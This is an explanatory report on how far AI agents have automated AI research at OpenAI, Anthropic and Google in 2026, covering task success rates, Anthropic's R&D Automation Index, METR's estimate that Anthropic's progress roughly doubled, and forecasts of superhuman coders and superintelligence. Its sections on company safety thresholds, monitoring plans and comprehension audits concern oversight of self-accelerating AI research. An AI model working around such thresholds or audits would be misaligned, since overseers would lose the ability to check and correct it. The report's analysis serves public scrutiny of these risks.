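| Organisational records | Headcount; how a company divides its computing power; computing as a share of research spending | Whether a company is reorganising around AI | Many other things change these numbers |

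Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together, since a measure such as headcount is hard to interpret alone. A company may need fewer researchers as AI takes over their work, but headcount could also rise shortly before full automation, because people can become more valuable when the tasks AI still can't do slow everything else. Records of how researchers spend their time would help to distinguish these cases. If a company kept hiring while its researchers moved from writing code to checking it, AI would probably be taking over a good deal of the work.

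Surveys may miss the largest labor savings, because once AI does a task entirely, researchers may stop thinking of it as part of their job and leave it out of their answers.

### OpenAI's record of real tasks

OpenAI published unusually detailed records in reports from September and November 2026. Between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March.

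In September, OpenAI explained that it judged success by having an AI agent classify the tasks researchers had given to coding agents. The length of a task was an estimate of how long a person would need. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the November report uses an updated method. It also describes what agents complete on their own, whereas many of September's successes had involved human help.

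Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably makes the agents look more capable than they are. They are best at tasks with a clear result, such as a program that either runs or crashes, and much research ends without a clear result.

Success rates also vary widely between kinds of work. In November OpenAI reported a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives two more rates: 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments to train and evaluate models.

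The two lowest of these rates are for programming, which most people consider the agents' strongest skill. This is some evidence that OpenAI was still well short of having a superhuman coder in October. But the categories may differ in typical length, which would explain part of the gap.

Because success rates vary so much between kinds of task, the average can rise even if the agents don't improve. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks, and these are the only two kinds. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of tasks, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47%. OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the gain, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026).

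This warning is worth taking seriously. Between January and August, agent use grew notably in technical help and monitoring, where agents succeed most often. Researchers also began to delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower the average. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing a monthly rate for each kind of task, or by recalculating the average with the mix of tasks held constant.

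Even a perfectly measured success rate leaves out the tasks that researchers never give to agents. If researchers gave agents only one in five of their two-to-four-hour tasks, a 46% success rate would mean that agents completed about 9% of all tasks of that length.

### Spending, ideas and staff opinion

OpenAI's researchers seem to delegate a lot of work to AI agents. In October the median researcher's daily use of agents would have cost a customer $2,400, or $600,000 over 250 working days. At the 90th percentile, it would have cost $23,000 a day. These figures are relevant to one of Chan and colleagues' organisational metrics, the share of research spending that goes on computing, although OpenAI's own costs are presumably below its list prices.

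iXBT puts agent activity at 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, up from 0.5, and Infobae dates the lower figure to May. Agent time is an input to research, however, and an hour of it may be worth much less than an hour of a person's, as it was in Sumner's port of Bun.

Output is harder to measure. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a great deal. A drop in requests for human help may be better evidence. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. The number of posts on one of the main internal help channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those questions went instead. Nobody had set targets for attendance or posts, so there was little reason to game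 them.

OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what their team would give up to keep its coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of its people or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. The question about people resembles the test for an automated coder, which is whether the company would rather lose all its software engineers than its AI. The 40% answer suggests that OpenAI's staff think their agents are some way from passing that test, though no longer very far.

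The comparison is loose because the question was hypothetical, the teams include researchers as well as engineers, and three months is short enough that teams could postpone some of the work only people can do. METR's trial also showed that developers can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In another OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024.

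Researchers' accounts of who had the main ideas behind OpenAI's recent models bear directly on research taste. Researchers in pre-training, the first and broadest stage of a model's training, credited people with every central idea for GPT-6 Astra. They described developing ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to Infobae, one credited Codex with key insights, and another said that an idea only started to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

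The interviews are a few people's recollections, and Chan and colleagues warn that researchers may understate AI's part in important decisions to protect their reputations. OpenAI's logs are consistent with the interviews, since high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of the text its agents produced. But the logs are weak evidence of how much AI contributes to important decisions, because the decision to scale up an idea may take one sentence, while the code for it runs to thousands of lines.

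### Shares of code and shares of work

AI companies more often publish the share of their code that AI writes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report 75% or more, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*.

This measure can give the same share in very different situations. Suppose a team writes 100,000 lines of code a year. If AI takes over 80,000 of those lines, its share is 80%, and the team saves much of its time. If people still write all 100,000 lines and AI adds 400,000 that nobody would otherwise have written, AI's share is also 80%, but the team saves no time.

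The share of code written by AI also doesn't show who decided what to build or how much of the result a person had to correct. It becomes hard to interpret near 100%, because a rise that looks small, such as from 90% to 99%, could mean that people write only a tenth as much code as before.

AI can write a large share of a company's code without speeding up its AI research much. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that some components of AI research are becoming automated while humans remain involved, but that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration". AI was already writing most of Google's new code at the time.

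Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tries to measure more than code. It sorts the company's AI research and development into levels on a scale that Epoch AI devised. At the "leads" level, AI completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or higher.

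An AI system that leads a task in this sense is still far from a superhuman AI researcher, because a person has chosen the task and has to supervise the work. *Comprehension Audits* adds that the supervisor can approve the result without understanding it.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A model may overlook the same faults as the model whose work it rates, and if Anthropic used a newer rater in August, part of the rise could come from that change. Anthropic could check the ratings by having researchers rate a random sample of their own projects and comparing the answers.

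METR examined Anthropic's internal records in the autumn and found that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people rather than through fully autonomous contributions, as quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This outside finding is consistent with an index on which Claude contributes to nearly everything but leads only about a quarter of it.

Like the share of code, the index can rise just because AI adds to the total amount of work. If a team does its usual 100 tasks and has Claude lead 35 more that nobody would have attempted without it, Claude leads 26% of the work (35/135) without having taken over any of the usual tasks. The extra tasks may still be valuable, but they don't bring the company closer to not needing its researchers.

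Zvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who expects from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and may be close to full automation by the end of that year. Forecasts like this, which extrapolate from the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, depend mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. A straight line through 1% and 26% reaches 51% in February 2027, while an S-shaped logistic curve through the same points reaches 92%.

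### Real tasks and benchmark horizons

With the Gemini 4 Argon release, Google published a chart of success rates by task length much like OpenAI's. Using both companies' data, Naam estimated that their agents complete real tasks 80% of the time when the tasks are about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

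Naam compares these figures with 80% horizons predicted from benchmark scores. He uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Among the models that METR has tested, the 80% time horizon doubled with each rise of about five ECI points. This conversion gives a horizon of about six hours for Google, 41 times its real one, and about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its real one. The original *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100.

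The conversion is rough, but an error in it is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 25 ECI points. Epoch AI puts recent progress at 14 points a year, so to explain the gap, the conversion would have to be off by nearly two years of progress.

A more promising explanation is that METR and OpenAI may base task lengths on different people. METR times people who are new to the problem. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, they would be much shorter for the same task. Correcting for the tenfold difference that Naam accepts as possible would leave gaps of about threefold and fourfold. Correcting for a factor of 18, the largest difference found between METR's contractors and its own staff, would shrink the gaps to about twofold. OpenAI's September post refers only to the time "a human would take", so outsiders can't tell how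 large the correction should be.

**Ambiguous tasks** also matter, especially at a high success rate. Somebody has usually solved a benchmark task before an agent attempts it, but a researcher may ask for something that turns out to be impossible. If one request in five were impossible, a perfect agent would succeed 80% of the time, and no real agent would have an 80% horizon. Naam's adjustment allows for this, but its size is a matter of judgement. The best correction would be to measure how often researchers finish the same tasks themselves.

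The third complication is **which tasks researchers hand over**. Someone who can do a job in ten minutes has little reason to write instructions for an agent, so the short tasks that agents receive may be unusually awkward. An 80% horizon of 9 or 16 minutes depends on these tasks, so it could be too short. But researchers also learn not to delegate work they expect an agent to fail at, which makes the horizon look too long. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

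All three could make real horizons look shorter than they are, but a constant error would not widen the gap with benchmarks over time. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than one would predict from benchmarks.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. The table is based on a logistic curve like METR's, fitted to the success rates for the two length groups as if their tasks took 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints of the groups).

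| Horizon on OpenAI's real tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, only a little slower than recent estimates of the benchmark trend. The 80% horizon hardly changed, but its figures are much less certain because they extend the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of minutes. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly coincidence, since his figure includes an adjustment that this one doesn't.

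Naam's argument is therefore strongest for work that has to succeed most of the time without supervision. It is weaker as a claim that real-world progress is generally slow, because agents improved a lot on long tasks. The curve may have flattened because agents improved much more at some kinds of work than at others, or because researchers changed what they delegated. Two length groups aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

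### Measures without thresholds

The companies define nearly all of these measures themselves. OpenAI decides what counts as a success, and Anthropic decides how to apply the word "leads" to its own work. Their figures also can't be compared with each other, because OpenAI's 46% is a success rate for tasks that researchers chose to delegate, while Anthropic's 26% is a share of all its AI research and development.

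Outside reviewers can help only as far as a company lets them. METR's review of Anthropic covered staff surveys, code output, spending on agents, headcount and about 15 interviews. These include several of the metrics that Chan and colleagues recommend. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, but readers can't check the findings themselves.

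According to *Comprehension Audits*, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said what value of these metrics would make it limit its use of AI in research. For example, the share of work led by Claude could rise from 26% to 60% without triggering any decision Anthropic had committed to in advance.

Anthropic's safety policy does have a broader threshold, for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that, on her reading of the policy and her colleagues' report, Anthropic appeared to have already crossed it. That threshold concerns the pace of progress rather than the amount of work AI does, and Cotra, an outsider, had to judge it partly from evidence the public can't see.

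Good thresholds for these numbers are hard to choose. *Comprehension Audits* cites a survey of 25 AI researchers in which one objected that more concrete red lines have less to do with the dangers they stand for. For example, a limit of 50% on the share of code written by AI would be easy to check, but Google passed that level without finding any significant acceleration. A company could still attach a modest commitment to a rough measure, such as an outside review once AI leads half of its research.

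*Comprehension Audits* proposes a different kind of limit. Independent auditors would pick an important experiment or change and question the people responsible for it, who would have to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could.

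## Has AI made AI progress faster?

AI can do much of a company's research without making its models improve any faster. Measuring AI's effect on progress requires comparing how fast models improved before and after agents became useful, then separating the agents' effect from everything else that changed. The most thorough attempt is METR's investigation of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear answers, and that AI was probably the main cause. Some acceleration looks real, but the evidence for a full doubling, and for how much AI contributed to it, is weaker.

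### One scale for every model

Models from different years have rarely taken the same tests, because developers drop benchmarks once they are saturated. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this with item-response theory, the method that Fithian applied to time horizons. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

Expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is the same logistic function as in METR's success curve. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise as models pass that point. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit the models' actual scores.

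Testing the same model on two benchmarks lets us place both on one scale. Suppose both have a slope of 0.1, and an old model scores 50% on the easier one, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. A newer model scores 73% on the same benchmark, so its capability is 10 points higher than the old model's. It scores 27% on the harder benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 10 points above the newer model's capability. The old model was never tested on the harder benchmark, but its capability is 20 points below that benchmark's difficulty, so it would score about 12%.

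The index has no natural zero or unit, so a model at 160 is not 7% more capable than one at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and comparing growth rates from different years assumes that a point represents the same gain in capability everywhere on the scale, which depends on the logistic curve being the right shape. This assumption matters most near the top of a benchmark. With a slope of 0.1, a rise from 98% to 99% counts as 7 points, or half a year of progress at the industry's recent rate of about 14 points a year. A handful of faulty questions could hide or create that rise.

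A single score also hides a model's strengths and weaknesses, and it reflects only the kinds of work that benchmarks cover, mostly tidy problems with checkable answers. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum commenter suggests that the index may even be biased towards straight lines, because people design new benchmarks in response to what the latest models can do.

Naam's rule of thumb, that about five points double the 80% time horizon, gives the index a more concrete meaning:

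Doubling time in months = 12 × 5 / (points per year)

At 15 points a year, the horizon doubles every four months and grows eightfold in a year. At 29 points a year, it would double about every two months and grow more than fiftyfold. A modest-looking change in the index's slope therefore greatly changes what one would expect models to do a year later.

The index had already started rising faster before agents could have contributed much. Epoch AI tested four measures of capability and found strong evidence that three of them, including the index, had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models. Anyone who claims that agents have caused a new acceleration has to show that it isn't a late effect of the earlier one.

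### Anthropic's own index

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, the AECI, which it can apply to unreleased models. The AECI uses internal benchmarks as well as public ones, so *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the company's April results, warns that its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. AECI scores do track METR's time horizons fairly well. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks this would make sense if the AECI includes a lot of coding by agents.

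In the April results, which Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, the measured acceleration depends heavily on which model marks the change in trend. If the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it changed one model later, with Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The second estimate comes almost entirely from the jump between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which were two months apart. Nobody could tell in April whether that jump was the start of a steeper trend or a one-time gain.

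### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had more models to work with. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal records from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Zvi quotes a list of the material, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, the efficiency of algorithms over time, and records that credited progress to particular staff. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR also interviewed staff but did not ask to try the unreleased models.

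METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. Its main published estimate is that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). By that estimate, Anthropic had made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

Most of the METR staff on the project also judged, from all the evidence they had seen, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

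Three of the models in the analysis were unreleased. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Models 2, 3 and 4 and says their training finished between July and October. Unreleased models have no release date, so METR could use the day most Anthropic employees got access to them. Zvi notes that an earlier Anthropic estimate was about 1.7 and that the internal models raised it to 1.9. These models also make a lasting change in the trend more plausible, since a single leap at Mythos Preview would not explain why later models kept improving at the faster rate.

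The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the error in each model's score. It leaves out uncertainty about which models belong in the analysis and how task difficulty is distributed. When METR changed the assumption about difficulty, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The estimate depends on whether a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale, which more data of the same kind won't settle.

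METR was confident that training compute did not explain the acceleration. Anthropic was certainly using more compute, but compute had been growing for years, and steady growth would produce steady progress. Compute could explain the change of pace only if it had started growing faster, and METR had the internal figures to check whether it had.

METR was more tentative about what did cause the acceleration. It attributed most of the acceleration in October 2026, perhaps 80%, to AI, and thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. If progress is now twice as fast and 80% of the increase is due to AI, progress without the additional help from AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI's contribution is a factor of 2/1.2, or about 1.7. This factor is relative to 2024 and 2025, when researchers already had some help from AI, so the speed-up compared with no AI at all would be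 somewhat larger.

The timing supports METR's attribution. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that the acceleration began around October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. She adds that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it lasted. Continued hiring might explain that, however. One of the researchers METR interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and dprkay found another whose favoured interpretation appears in the public report only as "[redacted non-AI factor]". Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

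METR's full report was about 100 pages long before Anthropic's redactions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions make the 80% figure almost impossible for outsiders to assess. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

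There is some reason to trust that judgement. METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, because research usually has diminishing returns and depends on ever more computing power. Rodriguez reports that the redacted evidence made METR take the twofold estimate more seriously, and that Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thinks this evidence influenced METR's conclusion more than the benchmark scores did.

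### Reasons to doubt the doubling

METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Others have reanalysed the published graph. According to Rodriguez, the philosopher Toby Ord allowed for a single leap at Mythos, which came from a much bigger training run. The versions by dprkay include both a leap and a steeper trend.

| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
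|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times |
| METR, with other assumptions about difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| Ord, with a single leap at Mythos | about 1.4 times |
| dprkay, with a leap and a steeper trend | 1.6 to 1.7 times |

Ord's argument is compatible with METR's finding about compute. Compute could have grown at the same average rate as before but with a leap, if one unusually large training run followed several modest ones. A straight line fitted to models from before and after the leap would then be steeper than the underlying trend. The reanalyses by dprkay suggest that a leap can't fully explain the faster progress, since growth also seems faster afterwards. But they fit both a leap and a change of slope to very few AI models, so the exact values of 1.6 and 1.7 are very uncertain.

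Naam raises a different objection, that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from starting behind the leading models. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, which would make its recent growth look more impressive than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are, which would make the comparison with other companies misleading.

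*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts that began in 2024, gives the most detailed version of this argument. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, but the best models in the industry did not speed up twice and are not improving at four times the original rate. On this account, Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI did, and coding agents may have contributed little to its speedup.

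The timing does not fit this explanation well, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before the company's progress sped up. The explanation could still be right if Anthropic began using the method on a large scale only later. But it also raises a question about METR's account. OpenAI has had capable coding agents too, so if agents doubled the pace at Anthropic, they should have caused a second acceleration at OpenAI. Epoch AI's public index shows no clear sign of one, but the companies' best models are internal, so a recent acceleration might not yet be visible from outside.

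Time horizons don't show a doubling in the pace of progress either. Faisal reported in November that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. By Naam's rule, that corresponds to about 17 points a year on the index, not far above the usual 15. Faisal's figure covers models from several companies and may average over a period that began before the acceleration, so it is stronger evidence about the industry than about Anthropic.

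Naam also summarises an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out only training compute, so both findings may be correct. AI could also be the cause even if inputs rose. If a company spends heavily on running its own agents to do research, an economist could count the money as an input while METR counts the result as AI's contribution. Imas and Garicano leave open how much of the gain came from AI.

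The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to test whether catching up could explain METR's result. Rodriguez reports that he expected to cast doubt on the finding but ended up convinced by it.

METR lists reasons its estimate could be too high or too low, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report's opening. It could be too high because Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, or because the AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers. It could be too low because some growth rates had recently risen further, and because the AECI has sometimes understated models' real-world effects.

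A future slowdown at Anthropic would favour the catch-up explanation, since a company can't keep catching up once it is in the lead. Separating the effects of reinforcement learning and agents is harder, because both could make progress permanently faster. But agents keep improving, so their effect should grow and should appear at every company that uses them heavily.

### Twelve times as productive

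Anthropic's staff report far larger gains than METR found. In informal Slack polls answered by emoji, employees using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, which is sensible because developers in its own trial thought AI had helped them when it had slowed them down. Even if every answer were accurate, the company's research would not be 12 times as fast.

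Suppose AI speeds up a share a of the work by a factor of s and leaves the rest unchanged. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the unaffected part still takes 1 − a, while the rest now takes a/s. The total speed-up is therefore:

Total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law. If 55% of the work becomes 12 times faster, the overall speedup is 1 / (0.45 + 0.046), or about 2. The 55% is the share that would reconcile the polls with METR's estimate, and nobody has measured the actual share.

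| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 6 times as fast | 12 times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 3.0 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 4.8 | 7.7 | 20 |

If the share stays at 55%, raising staff productivity from 6-fold to 12-fold increases the total speed-up by less than a tenth. Extending AI to more kinds of work matters much more. A company's coding could therefore become much faster with little effect on its models, and progress could jump once AI also took over choosing experiments and interpreting results.

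The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but in practice they do more of the tasks that have become quicker. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. The formula leaves out the value of those extra experiments, so it can understate the benefit of AI. It can also overstate the benefit if checking AI's output slows the remaining work.

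METR's Thomas Kwa used a related approach to estimate researchers' productivity from code. Anthropic had said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) notes that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. But if each line is as useful as before, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. These are his own views, and others at METR disagree.

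It is doubtful that each line of code still accomplishes as much as before. In Demirer and colleagues' data, AI raised the number of lines far more than the number of pull requests, which suggests that AI-written changes are much longer. If Anthropic's code has also become wordier, eight times as much code could be quite a small gain.

### Waiting for chips

Computing power is the most obvious limit on how much faster workers can speed up research. If a project takes five days of people's time and five days of running experiments, AI that did all of the people's work instantly would only halve the total time. The limit is tighter for a whole company, because its researchers share a limited number of chips. Once those chips are fully in use, more ideas only make the queue longer, unless researchers choose better experiments, run smaller ones, or make their code more efficient.

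Limited compute also makes it harder to infer AI's share of the work from the pace of progress. If, for illustration, the pace with a fixed supply of chips rises with the square root of the amount of research work, doubling it would take four times as much work. With a 12-fold gain on each task, AI would have to be speeding up 82% of the work, compared with 55% under the simple formula. A doubled pace could therefore mean that AI has taken on about half of the research or most of it.

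METR looked for limits on ideas, data, training compute and compute for experiments, and found no evidence that any would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so readers can't tell which limits came closest to preventing progress.

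Running agents also requires chips. In August, according to dprkay, OpenAI's heaviest users were using agents worth $7,500 a day at list prices, and the figure had doubled in about five weeks. He expected the cost to become unsustainable after only a few more doublings, even if the true cost was a tenth of the list price. By October the figure had tripled. Companies can reduce this cost with more efficient models, but chips that are running agents can't be used to train models or run experiments.

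### Lines the companies have drawn

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez says that by then the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development. METR calls this an early-warning threshold, and crossing it need not mean that the models are already dangerous.

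OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own levels. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says a model has "High" self-improvement capability if it helps every researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, sustained for several months. By Amdahl's law, a fivefold speed-up requires AI to accelerate at least 80% of the work, while a twofold speed-up requires at least 50%. OpenAI's highest level is therefore much harder to reach than Anthropic's threshold.

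The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describe one level at which AI makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and another at which AI can automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost. The word "substantially" leaves much to the company's judgement. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration, which would put it below both levels.

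Anthropic's case shows how hard such a threshold is to apply. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR (2026) agreed in its May review but considered the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, counted a missing answer as a "no", and not considered that AI might greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

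The public version of the August risk report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. It put the central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Working from the private figures, METR got a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator. In its view, readers would have learned more if Anthropic had described the speed-up as about twofold instead of saying that it was below two.

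METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2. With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, a company that waits until it is sure it has reached 2 will act late, and one that acts as soon as 2 is possible may act a year early. Anthropic could avoid this by deciding in advance how much uncertainty it will tolerate.

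The doubling could also refer either to the overall pace of progress or to AI's own contribution to it. METR's figure for the overall pace is about 2, and METR tentatively puts AI's contribution at about 1.7. A company could therefore truthfully report that it had reached the doubling threshold on one reading but not the other.

Anthropic's automation index, published in September, did not settle the question. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reported the company as saying that Claude was not yet fully autonomous in any area it measured. Around the same time, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times, which could be above or below the threshold.

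On 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its policy. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has said in a different document, the latest filing for its stock market listing, that it has crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models. When she wrote, Anthropic had not said what it would do as a result, only that it was evaluating the implications.

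## From these milestones to general superintelligence

In *AI 2027*, reaching each milestone speeds up progress toward the next. AI that writes all the code makes experiments faster, and AI that does all the research builds its own successors. The argument for general superintelligence depends on the further claim that those successors will also be better than humans at nearly every other kind of thinking.

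These milestones might not lead to general superintelligence, even if a company has enough chips. Ideas may become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. And an AI that is superb at AI research might still be poor at designing a clinical trial or negotiating a treaty.

### The AI Futures Model

The most detailed forecast of this sequence is a model that the AI Futures Project released in December 2025. It tracks effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. If a new method gets the same result with half the chips, effective compute has doubled. The model's three stages follow the same order as *AI 2027*. The first ends with an automated coder and the second with a superhuman AI researcher. In the third, AI does all the research, comes to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then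 reaches superintelligence, meaning its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional.

The model's main inputs all concern AI research: the supply of chips and researchers, how quickly coding and research taste improve as effective compute grows, and how quickly ideas become harder to find. The project calls its conversion from research ability to general ability "very rough", so the model is least informative about the step from superhuman AI research to general superintelligence.

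The forecasts have moved both much earlier and much later. The timelines model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 gave medians of 2027 to 2028 for the superhuman coder, though Lifland's own median was 2030. He explains in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing.

With median inputs, the December model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, three to five years later than the old model did. Most of this difference came from corrections to the model. About two years came from reducing the estimated effect of early automation, because the old model had a bug and largely left out diminishing returns to research. Another year came from accounting for the chips that experiments need.

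Between December and April, the forecasts moved earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project attributed this mainly to faster growth in time horizons. The medians moved slightly earlier in August 2026. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast that month, gave the automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

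A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog quotes Kokotajlo's August medians for the later milestones: November 2028 for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything and December 2028 for the superhuman AI researcher. The reader asked why the superhuman AI researcher comes second, since an AI that matches all top experts should already match the best AI researchers. The one-month gap is tiny compared with the uncertainty, as the 80% range for the superhuman AI researcher in one version of Kokotajlo's forecast runs from April 2027 to September 2036.

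All the August dates are conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies slowed development, a missed date would not show that the forecast was wrong.

### Extrapolating the speed-up in coding

Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model, but their forecasts differ by about two years, mostly because of one input. In April, Kokotajlo thought an 80% time horizon of one year would be enough for an automated coder, while Lifland's median was 125 years. Lifland wrote on the AI Futures Project's blog that using his own figure would delay Kokotajlo's date by 14 months. He thinks their figures differ because Kokotajlo requires less reliability and expects the necessary tasks to be shorter.

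Time horizons are a poor basis for a forecast if two people who work together can disagree by a factor of 125 about what they mean. In August the AI Futures Project therefore gave more weight to the speed-up in coding. Its simplest version assumes that the gain from AI, which is the speed-up minus 1, doubles at regular intervals:

Months to an automated coder = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

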